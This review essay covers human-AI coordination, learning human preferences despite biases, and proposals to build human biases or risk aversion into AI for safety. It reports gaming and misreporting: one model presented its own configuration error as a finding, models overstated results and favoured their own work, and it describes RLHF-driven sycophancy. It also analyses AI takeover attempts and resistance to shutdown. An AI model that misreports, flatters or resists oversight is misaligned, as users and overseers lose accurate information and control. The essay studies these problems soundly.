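Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it for a shared score. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks easily block each other. An AI that had learned by playing with copies of itself did very well with another copy and much worse with people.

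The researchers then recorded people playing together and trained a model to imitate them. They trained a second AI to score as highly as possible with that model as its partner. Overall, this AI did better with real people than the one that had practised with itself, though the advantage varied between kitchens.

Practising with oneself works much better for a two-player contest like chess than for a shared task like cooking. A chess player who has prepared for a perfect opponent loses nothing when the opponent turns out to be weaker, but a cook who has prepared for a perfect partner can lose a lot when the partner makes mistakes. Suppose an elaborate plan earns 10 points if the partner does exactly the right thing and nothing otherwise, while a simple plan earns 6 points with almost anyone. An AI that expects its partner to be a copy of itself will choose the elaborate plan. If a human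 partner does the right thing only 40% of the time, that plan earns 4 points on average, so the simple one would have been better.

The AI that worked best with people in this experiment had learned to respond to an imitation of them, not to imitate them itself. Later work suggests that an AI can learn to be a good partner without any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an AI with a varied collection of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. People scored higher in Overcooked with this AI than with one that had practised with an imitation of people, and they preferred it. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained an AI in a huge number of different kitchens instead of varying its partners, and it also worked well with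 people it had never met.

An AI needs to cope with how its partner acts, and resembling the partner is only one way to do that. Similar habits matter more when people have settled on one of several workable conventions, such as driving on the left, because an AI that learns alone may settle on a different one.

Diplomacy has many such conventions. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe, write down their moves in secret and reveal them together, so they need to guess who will support whom. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, worked on a version in which players can't send messages. They trained an AI to seek good moves but penalised it for straying from human habits. If people choose move *a* with probability *h*(*a*), and *u*(*a*) is the move's expected value, the AI chooses it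 with a probability proportional to

*h*(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ)

A large λ keeps the AI close to human play, and a small λ lets it give more weight to a move's value. If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth one point more, the AI chooses B 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.25. The AI never chooses a move that people would never make, however good it looks.

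In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of this AI had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Diplomacy is also a contest, so the result doesn't measure cooperation alone. But knowing how people play evidently helped the AI do well against them.

Chess can be used to test whether stronger players make better partners. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess programs with much weaker ones that imitate human players. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it. In the other, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose the move. Teams with a program trained for these formats beat teams with a leading conventional program, even though the trained programs were worse at ordinary chess. A strong move is a poor choice if the partner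 won't understand how to follow it up. But some of the advantage may have come from setting traps for the opposing team's weak member, and the weak partners were programs imitating people, not actual people.

How people treat a partner also depends on what they think it is. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partners were bots. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate in return. If so, an AI could behave exactly like a good human partner and still get less cooperation.

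Much real work involves both pooling judgments and coordinating. Dr Adams and Dr Brandt need the same names for parts of the lung and the same routine for handing over a patient, but they catch more cancers if they look at scans differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews research on "shared mental models", meaning a team's common understanding of the task, the equipment, each member's skills and who does what. People and AI systems can share this understanding and still judge cases by different methods. Understanding each member's skills may even let the team make use of the difference.

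### What being a peer requires

People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a computer should be a partner. Tong contrasts two views. In 1960, the psychologist and computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to stop describing AI as a teammate and build "supertools" that people control. An AI doesn't have to be a peer to be useful. Someone who treats it as a tool can check its work, while an AI that acts as a peer has to do some of that checking itself.

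In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the models by the standards they use for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

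In a second test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 17, 2026), none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores evidently leave out much of what makes someone good to work with.

It can leave out, for example, whether a worker notices their own mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in the October test, it set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's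 gain, but the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

People make such mistakes too, which is why researchers review each other's work. But if a colleague can't tell which of ten steps went wrong, someone else has to check all ten, which removes much of the benefit of sharing the work. An AI that reliably marked the steps most likely to be wrong would be a better partner than a slightly more accurate one that never did.

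A peer also has to judge other people's work fairly. In the November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This would be particularly harmful when a team has to settle disagreements. If an AI always chooses its own answer over the radiologist's, the pair is only as accurate as the AI alone. Asking a copy of the AI to choose might not help, since it could share both the error and the preference.

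*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compares AI and human judgments of research ideas. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' papers, and AI evaluators agreed only weakly with their ratings. A fairly small model trained on these ratings did up to 27% better than leading models, so an AI can learn to judge more like experts.

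But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and an AI trained on their ratings could learn the same preference. Matching human judgment therefore does not guarantee fair judgment. A good reviewer can recognise good work done in an unfamiliar way, but neither people nor models seem especially reliable at this.

Finally, a peer answers for results by explaining what went wrong, putting it right and accepting the consequences. An AI can already do some of the explaining and correcting, to the extent that its explanations are faithful. Accepting the consequences is harder to transfer to an AI. A hospital can suspend a careless doctor, who has a career to lose, but when it stops using an AI, the developer, the hospital or the patients bear the loss.

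Shneiderman's objection to calling AI a "teammate" is strongest here, because the word can blur who is responsible. If a doctor must answer for a decision, she needs the time and authority to overrule the AI, even if they normally work as equals. She would still need both if the AI reasoned as she does, and she could notice fewer of its errors.

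## Must an AI understand human biases to learn what people want?

An AI that uses people's behaviour to learn what they want needs at least a rough understanding of their biases. It doesn't need to share those biases, just as an optician doesn't need to be short-sighted to work out how the world looks to a short-sighted patient.

Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they do or say. It is difficult because people don't always do what they want. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy it or may have been trying to quit for years, and an assistant that does their shopping should behave differently in the two cases. An AI that only had to predict the next purchase could ignore the difference.

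### One habit, several explanations

Most methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing an option is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

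Suppose Sam can have biscuits or fruit in the evening. If biscuits are worth 1 to him, fruit is worth 0 and β = 2, then

P(biscuits) = exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)] = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

If biscuits are instead worth −1 to Sam and β = −2, he tends to pick what he values less. Since −2 × −1 is also 2, he again chooses biscuits 88% of the time. Both explanations predict the same behaviour every evening, so however long the AI watches, it can't tell from his choices whether he would be better off with a full biscuit tin or without one.

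Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the AI sees. This is true even if the AI can predict everything the person will do, so more observations can't show which reward function is the right one.

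When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some bad explanations are probably simpler than the true one. For example, "this person wants to do exactly what they do" needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to describe the person's biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

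Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversed goals, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

Reward inference isn't hopeless, since people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want helps an AI. It means that β must be positive, which rules out the reversed explanation of Sam's evenings, but the AI still can't tell whether he is trying to give up biscuits.

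### Temptation on the way to lunch

One response is to build in a specific bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version of their model, a reward that is *d* days away loses value according to

value now = full value / (1 + *d*)

By this formula, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days (about $3.44) beats $100 in 30 days (about $3.23). Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $110, then change their mind and take the $100 when day 30 comes.

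In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along. The program infers that she either chose almost at random or preferred the café until she gave in to temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

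The researchers then showed the program three trips by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took the longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A version without present bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Both percentages are close to 50%, and there was no right answer to check them against because the person was fictional.

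Ignorance can also explain Alice's trip. When the researchers didn't tell people what she knew, some suggested that she hadn't realised the nearer shop was open. Inattention causes similar confusion. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may be reckless or may not have noticed the cyclist. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate biases in a driver's attention from the driver's actions. So far they have tested the method on simulated drivers in scenarios taken from real traffic.

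An AI that assumes the wrong human bias can do worse than one that assumes none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

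Observation also cannot show which of Alice's preferences is her real one. She wanted the café when she set out and a doughnut when she reached the shop. Evans and colleagues count the café as her real preference because they measure preferences without the discount for delay. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption too.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing the bias by having a neural network learn how people plan. They tested it on simulated people who moved around a grid towards squares they valued. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, present-biased, or wrong about how risky their moves were. Each type came in a consistent version and a noisy one. The researchers inferred what each one valued, then measured how much of the maximum reward an AI would obtain by acting on that inference. The table averages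 their published results over six consistent and six noisy types.

| Method | Consistent people | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the bias from tasks where it knows the goal | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns biases and goals together, starting from rationality | 87% | 86% |
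| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. A neural network only approximates planning, and they think this loses more than learning the bias gains. That was true for the consistent people, for whom an exact calculation did best even though its assumption was usually wrong. But the exact calculation did badly with the noisy people, while both learning methods worked adequately for both groups.

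When the network learned biases and goals together without first assuming that people are roughly rational, its score fell to about 3%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. The methods also assume that a person has the same biases in every task, but someone may be overconfident about deadlines and timid about money.

### When mistakes are informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an irrational person can be easier for an AI to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the AI knows how the person is irrational.

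In the noisy-choice model with β = 1, for example, Sam chooses biscuits about 52% of the time if he values them 0.1 more than fruit, and 95% of the time if he values them 3 more. A perfectly rational Sam would choose them every time in both cases, so his choices would show which he prefers but not how strongly.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences were, so an AI that watched them gave the true preferences a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake by going off the road, but only if they cared a lot about speed. An AI that knew how short-sighted the drivers were typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50%.

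The benefit depends on having the right model. When the AI treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one further away. The AI will wrongly conclude that the person values the two rewards about equally. An assistant that expects people to be as rational as GPT-4o predicted in the gambling experiments could easily make this kind of mistake.

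A rough model of a person's bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, an AI given the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed the person's mistakes were random. An AI needs a more precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. All the people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true preferences well enough to check the AI's answers.

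### Asking, and trying things out

An AI can also ask people for their reasons. Suppose someone watches two videos of a robot carrying a cup and prefers the one where it moves slowly along a wall to the one where it hurries across the room. The choice alone doesn't show whether the speed or the route mattered, but the explanation "it didn't spill anything" suggests that the speed did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method that uses short reasons like this to separate the cause of a preference from features that merely accompanied it, and to apply what it learns to new tasks.

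*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that language models learned preferences more efficiently from general reasons than from detailed ones, and that irrelevant reasons made learning harder. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the passers-by who chose between identical stockings were.

Another option is to change the situation and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish a user with confirmation bias in one environment from an unbiased user in another. Intervention can tell them apart if the bias depends on the user's beliefs. For example, someone who always buys the same brand of tools may be ignoring complaints about it, or may have good evidence that it is the best. An assistant could show them a reliable test of several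 brands and see whether they change their mind.

### What raters reward

Companies face the same problem when they train language models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula is the noisy-choice model again, with β = 1 and two options:

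P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A)]

The formula allows for random slips by raters, but it treats any consistent tendency in their judgments as a sign of quality. If raters keep making the same mistake, it becomes part of what the assistant aims for.

A much-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. In an idealised version of training, the new probability of a response is

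new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*s* × reward)

where *s* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. The reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. With *s* = 5, they rise to 0.25 × exp(5 × 0.41), or about 1.9, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time.

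To measure how often rewards favor agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models then scored 64 responses to each prompt that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, so ratings can also train a model to correct people.

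They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the rate at 20%. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in practice. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

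In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

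How much people like an answer can be a poor guide to how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Even so, people trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its responses higher.

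These ratings are ambiguous in the same way as the example of Sam's biscuits. Participants could have given the same ratings whether they wanted reassurance and got it, or wanted good advice and mistook reassurance for it.

Raters' preference for agreement may be weaker than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human comparisons between responses. In one set, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two sets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement was also often appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

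Small gaps can still matter because training amplifies them. Excluding ties, raters in the first set chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

The way a company collects ratings affects how much those ratings favour agreement with users. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In a project that recruited raters from five countries to study diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

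Raters may have other biases that interact with this one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict human preferences favoured responses with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, and longer ones 60.1% of the time. Companies can correct for length, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that doing so may push training towards other features raters like, such as sycophancy or a confident tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that strain on raters may also affect what they reward, though it proposes an audit and does not measure the effect. Removing biases one at a time is therefore risky without some idea of how raters make mistakes in general.

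### Modelling a mistake without making it

A system can model a human bias without having it. The program of Evans and colleagues represents the temptation of a doughnut shop, without being tempted itself, to make a better guess about where Alice wanted to eat. A sycophantic assistant, by contrast, can pick up its raters' preference for agreement through training that never marked that preference as a possible mistake.

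Similarly, Sam's assistant needs to know that people have cravings and roughly how strong they are, but it doesn't need to crave biscuits itself. His shopping history can't show whether he wants help resisting biscuits, so the assistant should also ask him, preferably when he isn't tempted by them.

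## Would giving an AI human biases make it safer?

Most human biases would probably not make an AI safer, and some could make it more dangerous. A few encourage caution, but developers can try to build in caution directly, without the errors of judgment that come with it in people.

### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) is the best-known proposal of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could handle most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Artificial stupidity means limits that designers build into an AI so that it matches human ability.

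Designers had already given software human flaws for other reasons. Video game programmers make enemies miss their first shot so that players can see where the attack is coming from. In 2018, Google demonstrated a phone assistant that said "uh" while booking an appointment. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use the same idea for safety. They noted that AI had gone from amateur to superhuman play at the board game Go within months, and feared that people could lose control of a system that improved as quickly at everything else. They therefore wanted to keep an AGI at or below the level of an average person by limiting its hardware, forbidding it to improve itself and giving it some human biases.

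The hardware limits cover both memory and speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that a brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits, but they would allow an AGI far less. They consider anything over 10 Gb unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 Gb and no person has all that knowledge to hand. Working memory would hold only two or three pointers to stored items. The AGI would also have to pause before each decision, following a rule from psychology called Hick's law. For *n* equally likely options,

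time to decide = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. The part of the delay that depends on the number of options is three times as long for eight options as for two.

Today's models are far over the storage limit, even if "Gb" means gigabytes, the more generous reading. Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which researchers made Centaur, has 70 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, it takes up 140 gigabytes, or 14 times the limit. The much smaller open models that Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* have 9 to 31 billion weights and need 18 to 62 gigabytes. (Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would bring the smallest under the limit.)

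Storage is also a poor measure of what an AI can do. A model with a web browser can read Wikipedia without storing it, and a chess program that runs on a phone can beat the world champion. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise a similar problem with speed, because an AGI might use better algorithms than the brain and get more out of each calculation. A speed limit on one copy also doesn't stop someone from running a million copies.

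They suggest preventing self-improvement by building in a rule against it or encrypting the AGI's code. They consider that the AGI might talk someone into changing the code, but think that an AGI of at most human intelligence wouldn't be persuasive enough. This isn't very reassuring, because swindlers of ordinary intelligence talk people into things every day.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit four limits to their approach:

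- It applies only if the first successful AGI is a set of neural networks that imitates the parts of the brain.
- Preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and may conflict with making the AGI corrigible, which means willing to follow instructions safely and to accept correction or shutdown.
- A system with such tight restrictions may be unable to achieve general intelligence at all.
- The design offers no way to build a safe AI that is smarter than people.

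*Artificial Stupidity* (2020), a shorter follow-up, kept the hardware limits but left out the list of biases. It called for a shared collection of data on human limits, which an AI designer would need to match those limits.

### Fourteen biases

The 2018 paper gives a one-line reason for each bias and reports no experiments.

| Bias | What it means in people | Hoped-for effect in an AGI |
|---|---|---|
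| Planning fallacy | Underestimating the time, cost and risk of one's own plans | Its plans to take over fail |
| Bandwagon effect | Adopting views because others hold them | It picks up the human values of its group |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for existing beliefs | It keeps finding reasons to help people |
| Conservatism | Changing one's mind too little when evidence comes in | It keeps its original values |
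| Courtesy bias | Giving a polite opinion instead of an honest one | It avoids offence and aggression |
| Functional fixedness | Seeing only the usual use of an object | It doesn't hack things or misuse them |
| Information bias | Seeking information that can't affect the decision | It thinks more and makes fewer errors |
| Mere-exposure effect | Liking things because they are familiar | Contact with people makes it well disposed to them |
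| Omission bias | Judging harmful acts as worse than equally harmful failures to act | It ranks bad actions far below leaving things alone |
| Status quo bias | Preferring things as they are | It favours inaction and actions that change nothing |
| Authority bias | Giving too much weight to authority figures | It prefers conventional values to extreme ones |
| System justification | Defending existing social arrangements | It defends human values and doesn't promote revolution |
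| Processing difficulty effect | Remembering better what took effort to understand | It prefers careful arguments to simple, harmful actions |
| Spotlight effect | Overestimating how much other people notice | It behaves the same under high and low supervision |

The planning fallacy would spoil an AI's plans, but it would also make those plans look easier than they are. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 2 and a failed one at −1. Trying is worthwhile if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

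*p* × 2 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which means any chance above one third. If the true chance is 10%, an AI that judges it correctly won't try. An AI that puts it at 40% will try, and will fail nine times out of ten. The bias therefore helps against an AI that would have tried anyway, but it can provoke an attempt by one that the real odds would have deterred. A failed attempt would at least warn people, though it could also do a lot of damage.

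Conservatism and confirmation bias protect bad values as firmly as good ones. Take the AI that looks after a city's river, and suppose it is 90% sure that "healthy" means passing the weekly water test. The city then explains what it really meant, which should count 20 to 1 against the AI's interpretation. A simple model of conservatism is

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^*c*

where *c* = 1 is the correct weight. The AI's odds start at 9 to 1, so with *c* = 1 they fall to 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and its confidence drops to 31%. With *c* = 0.3, it stays 79% sure of the wrong interpretation. The same stubbornness would help an AI with the right interpretation to resist a misleading argument. But a developer who could be sure that the AI had the right values from the start would have much less need for the bias.

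Authority bias would give power to anyone who can pose as an authority. An assistant that reads web pages and emails will see messages from strangers, some of whom may claim to be its developer or the police. It needs to check who sent each message, but authority bias would make it more likely to trust one that sounds official. Real authorities can also give harmful orders. The bandwagon effect and system justification have a similar weakness, because what they lead an AI to support depends on its surroundings. An AI that works mainly with copies of itself could adopt their values, and one that works for a dictatorship could defend it.

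Courtesy bias is close to sycophancy, which developers are trying to remove. An AI that avoids giving offence might not tell a user that their plan is dangerous. Functional fixedness would not prevent harm from weapons or hacking tools, because their usual use is harmful. It would also hinder an AI that looks for unusual ways a system could fail.

Three of the other biases could make an AI either safer or less safe. The mere exposure effect could make it fond of whatever it encounters most often, including other AIs. Information bias could lead it to read private files it doesn't need to see. A preference for careful arguments would not help when someone argues carefully for doing harm.

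The spotlight effect looks more promising, because an AI that always suspects an audience has a reason to behave well. But it would not improve how the AI acts if it knew no one was watching, and models are getting better at telling tests from real use. It also conflicts with another of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's suggestions, to keep the AGI from knowing that anyone is observing it.

### A preference for doing nothing

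Among human biases, omission bias and status quo bias come closest to being safety properties. An AI that leans towards inaction will take fewer drastic steps, whether or not it has been given good values.

Whether an omission bias makes an AI safer depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation if it isn't. The patient's condition is the same in both cases, so whoever made the schedule has in effect made the decision. If pressure is rising in a chemical plant, an AI with a strong omission bias might leave the valve closed.

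The two biases can also conflict when someone wants to switch the AI off. Resisting takes action, so omission bias favours allowing the shutdown. But the AI is already running, so status quo bias could favour keeping it running.

A rule that an AI must ask a person before doing anything irreversible would deal with much of the danger more directly than giving the AI the human bias that harm matters less when it comes from inaction.

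### Caution without the bias

Another way to make an AI cautious is to limit how hard it tries to get the best possible result. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) explain in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. An AI could be designed to do the same. If someone asked it to raise a factory's output by 10%, it would stop at the first plan that achieved this instead of searching for the most extreme one, although that first plan could still be terrible.

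A design called a quantilizer offers more of a guarantee. It ranks plans that people might make and picks one at random from the best tenth, for example. If one in every 1,000 human plans would be catastrophic, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 100 times, even if it scores well. A system that always takes the top-scoring plan might choose it every time. The AI that played Diplomacy while staying close to human habits used a related method. Both designs are only as safe as the human behaviour they start from, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is far too high for a system that makes many such choices.

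Developers can also train a model with extra weight on its worst results. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this using conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. Suppose one model gives 99 harmless answers and one with a harm score of 50, while another gives 100 answers that each score 1. The first model does less harm on average (0.5 against 1), but its worst five answers average 10, compared with 1 for the second model. Training that focuses on the worst cases therefore favours the second model. The paper reports that this method reduced toxic outputs while the models remained effective at writing text.

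Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies caution to the danger of a takeover. It recommends training AIs to value each extra amount of money or computing power much less than the one before. In its main example, an AI with wealth of *w* dollars has utility

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This AI prefers a certain $40, with a utility of 0.33, to a 50% chance of $100, with a utility of 0.32. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5. A promise of $394 is worth slightly more than that, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want a promise of more than half the universe to give up the same chance.

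One proposal is to make an AI risk-averse, so that people could pay it to cooperate even if its goals turned out to be bad. This fails if the AI is more confident that it can rebel successfully than that it will be paid, so it offers little protection against an extremely powerful system. Too much caution is also a problem, because an AI that cared almost only about certainty might steal $10 if it was nearly sure to get away with it, rather than accept a larger but less certain payment.

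### What the experiments have tried

No one appears to have published an experiment on training any of the fourteen biases into a model to make it safer. The closest work concerns risk aversion, which psychologists often count as a bias when people turn down gambles that would pay more on average. But an AI that values resources by Forethought's formula is consistent and isn't making a mistake.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned with small sums carries over to enormous ones. The question matters because nobody can safely train an AI by giving it real chances to take over the world. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes gambles, then gave it choices with astronomical stakes, where the safe option represented cooperating with people.

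The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% afterwards with the two best methods. A third method, which adjusted the model's internal activity while it was running, reached only 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over, but not consistently enough to rely on.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote first-person descriptions, including the statement "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to answer as if such a description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended situations instead of lists of gambles with stated odds. The two Gemma models learned the character well, but the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard gambles.

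The results changed when the researchers changed the format of the test. The best character-trained versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. With Gemma, direct training did at least as well as character training. On all four models, character descriptions worked better when they stated what the model is like than when they gave instructions for particular situations. Adding worked examples often made the results worse.

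The training also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which resembles the present bias that led Alice into the doughnut shop. In a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution, the largest model was too cautious on every gamble. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. The side effects suggest that developers who try to add one trait should check whether the training changes others.

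These experiments show that developers can make models well behind the leading ones choose more cautiously in hypothetical scenarios. The results can't establish how a much more capable AI would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

### Biases that help an AI learn

Other researchers want to copy human biases because they are useful. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue that these biases could help AI learn from little data when conditions keep changing. They wrote that they knew of no earlier proposal to put cognitive biases into machines, although Trazzi and Yampolskiy had suggested it for safety in 2018.

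Their argument relies on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance means how much they depend on the particular examples it learned from. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a more flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Apart from noise, which affects both equally, the simple rule's error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 9. If ten times as much data reduces both variances to a tenth, the errors become 4.1 and 0.9, so the flexible method is now more accurate.

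Simple heuristics like those people use can predict better than more complex models. Fabi and Hagendorff cite research in which one did so for cases of infectious disease. But they accept that machines with almost unlimited computing power and a stable, well-defined task probably gain nothing from copying people.

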